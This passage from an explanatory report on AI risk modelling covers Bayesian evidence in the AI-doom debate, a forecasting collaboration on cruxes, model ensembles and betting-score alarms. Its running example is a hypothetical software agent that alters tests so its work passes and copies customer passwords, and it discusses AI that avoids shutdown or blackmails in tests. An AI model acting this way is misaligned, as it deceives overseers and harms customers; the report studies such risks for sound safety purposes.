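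S.K. adds that no existing AI system could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. The absence of plots is therefore strong evidence against bad motives only if a weak system that had them would be likely to reveal them. If the probability of that is 90%, seeing no plots cuts the odds of bad motives to a tenth of what they were, but if it is 5%, the odds hardly change.

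This is a fair reply, but anyone who uses it has to be consistent. If blackmail in a test makes alien drives more probable, then a test without blackmail must make them less probable, if only slightly, since the probability can't rise on every possible result. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't rely on their six examples while dismissing the ordinary good behaviour of present systems as poor evidence.

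### Only one critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas must work on the first try after it.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap between AI systems that are easy to shut down and systems that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and correct them. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

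That record is good evidence that repeated correction works when a fault is visible, but much weaker evidence that it works when a system hides the fault. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its AI step by step and doesn't notice that one generation is misaligned until the next has become the company's adversary. A story can't show that this will happen, but it illustrates how much the optimists depend on the assumption that serious faults will become visible while people can still fix them.

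If there is only one attempt, nobody can test the decisive claim in advance and survive being wrong. The two sides could still test a related claim. Suppose developers take ten safety fixes that worked on one generation of AI systems and try them on the next, stronger one. Believers in gradual correction might give each fix a 90% chance of working again, and believers in the gap might give it 50%. If the fixes succeed or fail independently, nine successes would favour gradual correction by about 40 to 1, and five would favour the gap by about 165 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares might reject the 50% figure, because they expect fixes to fail only once a system can resist control. The test would then be useless for this dispute, but both sides would know that before running it.

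### The same objection in reverse

A defender of the book can also answer that a likelihood ratio of 1 favors neither side. If nobody can distinguish the pessimists' forecasts for today's systems from the optimists', those systems don't support the optimists either. This is correct, and it is the best reply to the claim that present evidence refutes the book. It also means that Barnett and colleagues should say what would persuade them that gradual correction is failing.

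However, the reply doesn't excuse a vague theory. Suppose that ten years ago an optimist had given a 90% chance that developers could easily make today's AI systems friendly, while a pessimist who thought that almost anything might happen gave 50%. The result would favour the optimist by 1.8 to 1. A model that spreads its probability widely loses some credibility each time a rival's more specific prediction comes true. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and have since insisted that their theory was always compatible with both. Without probabilities from the time, nobody can calculate how much these outcomes should count against their theory.

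### Twenty-two people look for a crux

Two sides can avoid arguments of this kind if they agree beforehand on an observation that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt at this that the Forecasting Research Institute made in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its forecasting tournament. The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

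The organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, debated online and met in pairs for video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about that risk.

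Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that group used. Other adversarial collaborations have also had modest effects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

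### How to score a crux

A good crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a score called the value of information. If C is the crux and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between a person's belief about catastrophe after the answer and the belief now, then

value = P(C) × D(belief after yes ‖ belief now) + P(not C) × D(belief after no ‖ belief now).

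The score is this value as a percentage of its maximum, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen. A score of 100% would mean that the answer to the crux settles whether the catastrophe will happen, and 0% would mean that the answer tells us nothing about it.

The table gives median forecasts for five of the questions. The figures in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

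| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
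| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 26% | 21% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether the alignment researchers would become less worried (median score 2.4%). For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried (median score 1.2%). Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. This may be reasonable, since those people would presumably have a reason, but it leaves open what that reason could be.

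Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants had only ten minutes for most questions, so the small differences between scores mean little.

### What one answer would change

The first question in the table did the most to bring the two sides together. It asks whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems have all three abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

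Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael, who is concerned, puts the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a yes from the evaluators at 31.5%. A yes would raise her estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. Her expected belief after the answer is

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%,

the same as her belief now. That must be so for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because a person who expected to become more worried should already be more worried. What she can expect is a change of some size, in one direction or the other. On average it is 0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5, or about 4.8 percentage points. Her score for this crux is about 1.4%.

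Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% after a yes and 0.196% after a no. The gap between the two is now 22.7 points, and it would grow to 30.3 after a yes or shrink to 19.2 after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues average these using a compromise between the pair's probabilities for a yes, about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The best crux in the study would therefore be expected to narrow the gap by about one point. The reduction is slightly larger on the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement, at about 5% of the original gap.

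The expected convergence depends on whose probability of the abilities appearing one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so she has no reason to expect convergence. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. In this pair, the expected convergence comes almost entirely from Blake's confidence that the abilities will not appear and that Yael will then worry less.

The same arithmetic limits how far any crux can be expected to move a sceptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. A low score therefore doesn't mean that sceptics would ignore the evidence. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if the evaluators found the three abilities, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

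### Why the answers settle so little

People can agree that an event has happened and still disagree about what it means. The participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups of participants were split. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that AI could produce that much growth only if people had learned to control it.

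People could disagree in a similar way about the three abilities in the METR question. One sceptic noted that an AI system might have them only in a very weak form and barely qualify. Someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine a more alarming system meeting the criteria than someone who doesn't, so their forecasts may differ partly because they are forecasting different events.

Consciousness researchers have met a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories, explains that every theory must make a prediction about each experiment. A theory that wasn't built for the experiment needs extra assumptions to make one, so its supporters hold the prediction only weakly. The search for a test that suits every theory can also produce one that is peripheral to all of them. A question about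 AI abilities in 2030 is probably peripheral for a sceptic whose main argument is that killing every human is very hard.

The longer-term forecasts suggest that the two models differ mainly on timing. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected long delays from robotics, slow adoption and the last few tasks that still need people. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise traces disagreement over existential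 risk to different beliefs about cause and effect.

A better set of cruxes might therefore include questions about those delays, such as how soon companies hand over whole jobs after an AI system can do most of the tasks. It should also cover combinations of answers, which the collaboration did not. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and arranged the resulting questions in simplified Bayesian networks, which can represent how the answer to one question changes the importance of the next.

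### One crux that has an answer

The question about mathematics now has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

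The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. By the participants' own account, it should hardly affect their views on catastrophe, since the question scored 0.3% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. Those scores may be too low, because the two groups disagree mostly about how fast things will happen, and the proof came years before the question's deadline, when both groups had expected the answer to be no.

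### Several models side by side

A safety team can get a second opinion without waiting for outside critics by maintaining several risk models with different structures, known as an ensemble. Jackson and colleagues report that the experts at their workshop were coming to expect this. One reason is that a regulator asking whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a different model from a company choosing between defences. The other is that comparing models can show which assumptions matter.

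In the simple case of the five tests from the first section, one model predicts that 3% of systems will pass all five and the other predicts 50%. The models differ only in whether they treat the results as independent, so the team knows what to investigate. A system that passes all five is 16 times as probable under the model in which the results share a common cause. Averaging the two predictions would give 27%, which is wrong under both models and would hide the disagreement about independence that the team most needs to resolve.

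Jackson and colleagues also hold that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar estimates, and that models with different estimates of the total damage can still be useful if they rank the same defence as best. This is right as long as the models don't all leave out the same thing. Suppose a company has three models of its office agent, which estimate the yearly loss at $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. All three include hidden instructions in documents but not the deletion of records at the end of long jobs. If the agent deletes records in 5% of 10,000 long jobs a year, at $10,000 each, that adds $5 million. Even with the lowest estimate for the other losses, the total is then $7 million, and all three models wrongly show testing long jobs to be a waste of money.

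Bayesian model averaging, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a way to combine an ensemble, can't repair this. It weights each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability:

p(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y), where the weights wₖ add up to 1.

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so no weighting of $2 million, $3 million and $4 million can produce $7 million. If every model assigns deleted records a probability of zero, the average does too.

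Averaging models can fail even when the truth lies between them. In the earlier case of an agent that succeeds half the time, a mixture with one-third of the weight on a success rate of 0.3 and two-thirds on 0.6 would give each attempt the correct probability of success. But updating by Bayes' rule shifts the weights. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, 99.9% of the weight is on 0.6, so the ensemble predicts almost the same thing as that one false model.

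Jackson and colleagues support the method by citing weather forecasters, who use it and get well-calibrated results. But forecasters can compare each model's prediction with the next day's weather and adjust the weights. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record of predictions checked against outcomes, so their weights stay close to what the team first assumed.

Averaging several models does not remove a fault they all share. The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study had each built their own model, and all five models were slow to raise their loss limits when markets became turbulent. A regulator who averaged the five limits would also have had a slow limit. A sixth model would have helped only if its limit responded to the previous day's turbulence, as the GARCH model's does, and if the regulator had looked at where it disagreed with the other five instead of averaging it in.

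## A procedure for testing a risk model

A safety team that keeps and compares several risk models still has to decide when one it relies on has failed. Jackson and colleagues report that the experts at their workshop counted validation and updating among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. With no catastrophes to check a model against and few good records of near misses, the experts did not agree on what standard a model should meet, but they proposed some partial remedies.

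### What teams can already check

The easiest check is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If the estimated damage hardly changes when an input doubles, an error in that input matters little. A team can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Both checks test only whether a model is stable, and they can't show the effect of a variable the model leaves out.

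A better check is to compare one part of the model with an experiment. AI companies already run uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task, such as a hacking challenge, with help from an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a study's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because afterwards the two will match automatically.

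Workshop participants thought it more practical to track assumptions. For each number in the model, the team records the assumptions behind it, the evidence for it and how confident they are. They then check incident databases, reports on criminal groups and logs of how people use the AI system for news that would undermine the number. Most participants wanted to update the model after events such as the arrival of a much more capable AI system, a new type of attack or the failure of a central assumption. Updating only on a fixed schedule could leave a model out of date when things change fast and waste effort when they don't.

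Not every company has a way to add newly discovered risks to its risk model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of companies' safety policies, scored G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, at 25% on this point. G42 reviews its policy regularly but has not defined how a newly discovered risk would enter its risk modelling.

Tracking and updating keep a model's numbers current. They don't tell a team when to stop adjusting the model and start doubting its structure.

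### Seven things to do before the results arrive

This proposed procedure combines methods from the earlier sections with a running score from statistics. Nobody has tried the whole procedure on a real risk model.

1. Write down the model's assumptions, including the structural ones, and what would contradict each.
2. Turn the model into dated predictions with probabilities.
3. Predict quantities that would change a decision.
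4. List the harms that the current tests and records could never reveal.
5. Record every repair to the model together with a new prediction.
6. Estimate how often incidents of a new kind occur.
7. Decide what will count as an alarm and what the company will do when it sounds.

A team can borrow techniques from intelligence agencies to draw up the list of assumptions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information, warns that analysts tend to see what their framework leads them to expect. It recommends techniques from a CIA manual, including a formal check of key assumptions and a comparison of competing hypotheses.

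### An agent that alters its tests

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that repairs software. Each job comes with automatic tests that the repaired program must pass. In the company's threat model, the agent sometimes alters a test instead of fixing the fault, a human reviewer fails to notice, and the program breaks down in use. With invented figures, the expected damage is

100,000 jobs × 0.5% with an altered test × 10% missed in review × $10,000 = $500,000 a year.

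The company has to decide whether to pay a second reviewer $8 a job. If that reviewer caught 90% of the cases the first one missed, the second review would save an average of $4.50 a job, so it wouldn't be worth the money. It would be worth it if the agent altered tests in more than about 0.9% of jobs.

The company writes down these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would contradict it |
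|---|---|---|
| The agent alters tests in 0.5% of jobs, whatever the job | 50 cases in a pilot of 10,000 jobs | Clearly different rates for different kinds of job |
| Reviewers miss 10% of altered tests | They missed 10 of 100 that the company planted | More misses in busy weeks |
| A missed case costs $10,000 on average | 30 earlier breakdowns | One breakdown that costs more than a normal year |
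| A second reviewer catches 90% of what the first one missed | None | Two reviewers who miss the same planted cases |

The table is useful before any results arrive, because the last row shows that the company has no evidence for an assumption the decision depends on.

Every month, the company has auditors closely examine 2,000 randomly chosen jobs. The model predicts 10 altered tests among them, with a probability of about 92% that the count falls between 5 and 15. The company treats this range as its 90% interval because counts are whole numbers and no range has a probability of exactly 90%. The count directly affects whether to add a second reviewer, who would pay for themselves at about 18 altered tests.

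The auditors look only at finished programs, so they could never discover that the agent copies customers' passwords while it works. The company therefore fully checks the agent's activity logs for 200 jobs a month. Of its 40 recorded incidents, 6 are each the only one of its kind, which gives a 15% chance that the next will be of a new kind. The company adds a note to its $500,000 estimate that the figure covers only one kind of failure.

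### Betting against the model

The company now needs a rule for deciding when its predictions have failed too often. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) describes someone who doubts a weather forecaster. The forecaster gives probabilities for whatever he likes, perhaps rain one day and the temperature the next. The doubter starts with $1 and bets each day at the odds those probabilities imply, never risking more than the money in hand. If the probabilities are right, no betting strategy makes money on average. Turning $1 into $1,000 within a year or two would therefore be convincing evidence against the forecaster.

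The factor by which the money has grown is the betting score. Let P be the probability that the risk model gave to each result and Q the probability that the doubter's bet implies. Then

score = product over all predictions of Q(result) / P(result).

Each factor is a likelihood ratio comparing the doubter's view with the model. If the model gives 90% intervals, 10% of results should fall outside them. A doubter who thinks the true figure is 30% multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each miss and by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 after each hit. If the model is right, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair.

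Here is the score for the company's first eight months, again with invented results.

| Month | Altered tests found | Between 5 and 15? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 2 | 13 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 0.47 |
| 4 | 17 | No | 1.4 |
| 5 | 16 | No | 4.2 |
| 6 | 21 | No | 13 |
| 7 | 20 | No | 38 |
| 8 | 25 | No | 114 |

The company had set its alarm to go off at a score of 20, which happens in month 7. If only two of the eight results had been misses, the score would be about 2. That would be no cause for concern, because even a correct model has a 19% chance of two or more misses in eight.

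Counts below five are also misses. If the agent had altered only two or three tests a month, the score would have risen in the same way, and the company would have learned that its model overstated the danger.

### Why the company can look every month

Checking an ordinary statistical test again and again until it fails produces many false alarms. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. The betting score allows this because of a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the model is right, then for any α between 0 and 1,

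Pr(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the company watches forever. The same limit applies to a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and stops on reaching $20. Fair bets can't raise the average amount of money above $1. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20, the average would be above 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible.

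In practice the chance of a false alarm is often well below the limit. With monthly 90% intervals and this bet, a correct model has about a 1.2% chance of setting off the alarm in its first year. But the alarm can be slow. If 30% of results fall outside the intervals, three times the expected 10%, the chance of an alarm in the first year is only 35%.

A company willing to wait until the end of December could do better by counting its misses once and rejecting the model if there were four or more. That test has a 2.6% chance of rejecting a correct model and a 51% chance of detecting the same fault. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) makes the same point about medical trials, where a test designed for a fixed schedule of checks can be more powerful than a score that can be checked at any time. But the company in the example would have had to wait another five months for the result.

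*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) used the same kind of score to monitor software that estimates a robot's position. The software did not account for a steady drift in the robot's movement. The test used 90% intervals and an alarm set to go off when the score reached 20. When the drift was small, none of 20 runs raised an alarm within 500 steps. Three did when the drift was twice as large, and nine did when it was four times as large. Even with the largest drift, more than half of the runs raised no alarm, so the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence that the software worked.

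### Choosing the bet and the alarm level

The doubter has to fix each bet before seeing the result it concerns, but may use earlier results to choose it. For example, a doubter who noticed after five months that all the misses were too high could then bet only on high counts. No bet should risk the whole score. A doubter who bet everything on a miss would multiply the score by 10 after a miss and by zero after a hit, and no later evidence could raise it from zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this betting the farm.

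A score of 20 is fairly strict. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) gives a rule of thumb by which a p-value of 5% corresponds to a score of about 3, and a p-value of 1% to a score of about 10. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. A company could take a quick look at the data at a score of 5 and raise the full alarm at 20. In the example, the quick look would come in month 6.

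In *There are natural scores* (2021), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objects that mathematics allows countless betting scores, so researchers need to justify their choice by the goals of the study. He also asks for examples in which the assumptions behind the probabilities are uncertain. The choice of score does matter, because the one in the table treats 16 altered tests and 60 altered tests as the same miss, although 60 would be far more alarming. A company that cared most about very bad months could bet on those instead. It should choose a score that suits the decision it has to make and write down the reason.

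### Predictions that fail together

Suppose the company also predicts each month's number of breakdowns and their total cost. A rise in altered tests would push up both, so all three predictions could easily fail together. If the company multiplied the three factors, one month in which all three failed would take the score from 1 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and set off the alarm. If the three always succeeded or failed together, a correct model would have a 10% chance of setting off the alarm in the first month alone, twice the promised limit.

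The company should therefore combine the three predictions into one bet by averaging their factors. Three misses give a factor of 3, two give 2.3, one gives 1.5 and none gives 0.78. The company multiplies only these monthly averages together. Averaging keeps the bet fair however the predictions depend on one another. Vovk and Wang proved in *E-values* (2019) that essentially no other method that treats all the factors alike does better. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) likewise recommends averages for dependent factors and allows products for independent ones.

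Multiplying from month to month is valid if each interval has a 90% chance of containing the result, given everything the company knew beforehand. Overlapping forecasts don't meet this condition. If the company predicted the total for the next three months, and did so every month, neighbouring forecasts would share two months and one bad month would count three times. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel note in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) that forecasts more than one step ahead can be dependent even when they are well calibrated. The simplest remedy is to score only periods that don't overlap.

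Ignoring dependence can make an alarm useless. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a related alarm, also set at 20, to a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as weather and traffic. The alarm is designed for data whose order carries no information. On artificial data that met this condition, it sounded in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data, where each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, it sounded in all 135 runs.

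Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift. The alarm sounded in all 60 runs because the system's own adjustments made the errors depend on one another. A company should run a similar test before it relies on its alarm. It can use its risk model to simulate a thousand first years, pass them through the same auditing and scoring steps, and count the alarms. In the example, it should count about a dozen.

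### Wrong rate or missing variable?

An alarm shows that the predictions have failed but not why. The simplest explanation is that the 0.5% rate was wrong. In eight months the auditors found 133 altered tests in 16,000 jobs, or 0.83%. If only the rate was wrong, the same model with this new rate should predict the following months well.

Adjusting a parameter to correct some predictions can make others worse. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of how often professional golfers sink putts from different distances. The model's only parameter was the typical error in the angle of the shot, and a value of 1.53 degrees fitted the original data well. New data received several years later included putts from up to 75 feet, and beyond 20 feet golfers succeeded less often than the model predicted. A larger angle error would have lowered the predictions for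 long putts, but also for short putts, where golfers were already doing better than predicted.

The model left out a second way to miss, which is to hit the ball too hard or too softly. Gelman and colleagues added this and a small general error term, and the new model predicted the success rate to within half a percentage point at most distances. The estimated angle error fell to 1.02 degrees, probably in part because the old estimate had included some misses due to force. The new data also showed more success with short putts, which may explain part of the fall.

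The company can look for the same signs, such as a fitted value that keeps drifting as data arrive. The auditors found altered tests in 0.64% of jobs in the first four months and 1.03% in the next four. The standard errors are about 0.1 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the model had the right structure, the estimates would fluctuate around one value and settle there.

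Another sign is that separate data sources require different values. Before the launch, the company ran 20,000 short jobs in its own laboratory, and the agent altered tests in 0.40% of them. This was close enough to the pilot's 0.5% that nobody worried. After the alarm, the company runs another 10,000 short jobs with the latest version of the agent and finds a rate of 0.41%. No single rate can fit both this result and the audits. There could still be an ordinary explanation, such as a stricter definition of an altered test in the laboratory, so the company has the laboratory staff and the auditors classify the same sample of jobs, and their classifications agree.

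The obvious difference between the two sources is the length of the jobs. Customers had begun to give the agent longer jobs, and the share lasting over an hour had risen from 5% to 40%. When the company divides the audited jobs by length, it finds altered tests in 0.4% of the short ones and 2.3% of the long ones. The original 0.5% was an average over the pilot's mix of short and long jobs, so it was correct for the pilot but became wrong once that mix changed.

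The difference could still be due to chance, so the company records job length as a possible repair to the model. It then tests this repair on data from new months and compares it with the simpler repair of raising the rate to 0.83%.

| Month | Share of long jobs | Prediction with a rate of 0.83% | Prediction with job length | Altered tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | 17 | 25 | 27 |
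| 10 | 50% | 17 | 27 | 26 |
| 11 | 55% | 17 | 29 | 31 |
| 12 | 60% | 17 | 31 | 33 |

The simpler repair gives a 90% interval of 10 to 24, and every month's result falls outside it. A new betting score against the repair passes 20 by month 11. The fault was therefore in the model's structure. Job length may still be a proxy for something else, such as difficulty, which the company could check by comparing long easy jobs with short hard ones.

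If the share of long jobs had stayed at 5%, the original model would have kept predicting well. It would still have been wrong in kind, but the error would not have affected the company's decision.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

The company can't wait until month 12 to act on an alarm in month 7. It should first widen its stated uncertainty. Refitting the single rate would give expected damage of $830,000 a year, with a 95% interval from about $690,000 to $970,000. But that interval assumes that the model's structure is right, and the alarm is a reason to doubt that. Once the company has divided the jobs by length, it can give a range that better reflects its uncertainty, from $400,000 if every job were short to $2.3 million if every job were long.

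It should also list rival explanations and look for measures that work under several of them. Suppose that in month 8, before the new laboratory results, it sees two plausible causes: longer jobs and a recent update that made the agent worse at every kind of job. The table gives the yearly saving from each measure, after the cost of the reviews, when 40% of jobs are long.

| Measure | If long jobs are the cause | If the update is the cause |
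|---|---|---|
| Second review of every job | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Second review of long jobs only | $510,000 | $100,000 |
| Return to the earlier version | $0 | $660,000, minus the value of the update |

A second review of every job is not the best measure under either explanation, but it works reasonably well under both, so it is a good choice for the few weeks the laboratory work takes. The laboratory results are then strong evidence against the update as the explanation, and the company can limit the second review to long jobs. If the company had accepted the simpler repair instead, it would have concluded that 0.83% was still below the 0.9% at which a second review is worthwhile, and done nothing.

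The measures rank differently under the two explanations, so the company lacks the agreement on the best defence that Jackson and colleagues value in an ensemble. It finds its safe choice by comparing the worst result for each measure.

### The price of a false alarm

If the original model had been right and the alarm due to chance, the second review would have cost the company $3.50 more per job than it saved, or about $29,000 a month. That is a tolerable cost for a false alarm, which has a probability of at most 5%. If the response to an alarm were to withdraw a product that hospitals depend on, an alarm level of 100 might be better, because it lowers the maximum probability of a false alarm to 1%. In the example, the higher level would have delayed the alarm by only one month. With a subtler fault that causes 30% misses, it would add about ten months on average.

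False alarms do the most damage when the response is automatic and has no limit. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the software adapt faster to the latest data. During one disturbance in the weather data, the alarm sounded every five to ten steps, and the software's error grew to twelve times what it would have been without the response. Han and Qu conclude that such alarms need a response that can do only limited harm when the alarm is wrong. For a risk model, an alarm could prompt a review with a deadline and a temporary precaution, but it should not change the model by itself.

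### How a team could cheat

A team can avoid alarms by making vague forecasts. For example, an interval from 0 to 100 altered tests would have contained every result. Arnold and colleagues test only whether forecasts are calibrated, so a vague forecast can pass as easily as a precise one. Some of Valentin's tests are designed to accept intervals that are too wide, because excess caution does no harm to a robot near a cliff. Wide intervals can do harm in a model of AI risk, because a company could use the low end to justify a release and a regulator could use the high end to justify a ban.

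The company can guard against this by requiring every interval to lie entirely on one side of the point where the decision changes. The interval from 5 to 15 meets this requirement, because a second review becomes worthwhile at 18. If an interval that reflects the team's real uncertainty includes that point, the model can't settle the decision and the team should say so. A doubter can also bet that the intervals miss too rarely. A bet on a 2% miss rate multiplies the score by 1.09 after each hit, but the score takes 36 hits in a row to reach 20, or three years of monthly results.

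Small changes in classification can also keep the alarm from going off. In month 5 the auditors found 16 altered tests, one more than the top of the interval. If they had classified one of these as a harmless edit, month 5 would have been a hit instead of a miss, and the score in month 7 would have been 10 instead of 38. Whoever classifies the cases should therefore not know the current score.

A team could also keep the score low by repairing the model every few months and restarting the score at 1 each time. A new model should get a new score, but the team should also keep the old score running, as a bet against the team's forecasts, whichever model produced them. In the same way, Shafer's weather forecaster may change his methods as often as he likes, and the doubter's winnings carry over.

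Critics of a model can cheat as well. If 20 of them bet independently against a correct model and publicise only the highest score, the chance that this score reaches 20 at some point could be as high as 64%. They can prevent this by agreeing in advance to average their scores. Ramdas and colleagues stress that anyone who averages scores must choose the weights before seeing the data.

The best protection is to give the bets to someone outside the team. Jackson and colleagues note that AI developers have strong commercial reasons to present their risks as small, and participants in their workshop held that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit it. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar division of roles, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

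An outside auditor still depends on the company for data, and a company that could be sued over an alarm has a reason not to look for one. Some participants in the workshop therefore favoured legal protection for developers who disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share safety data directly with their regulator.
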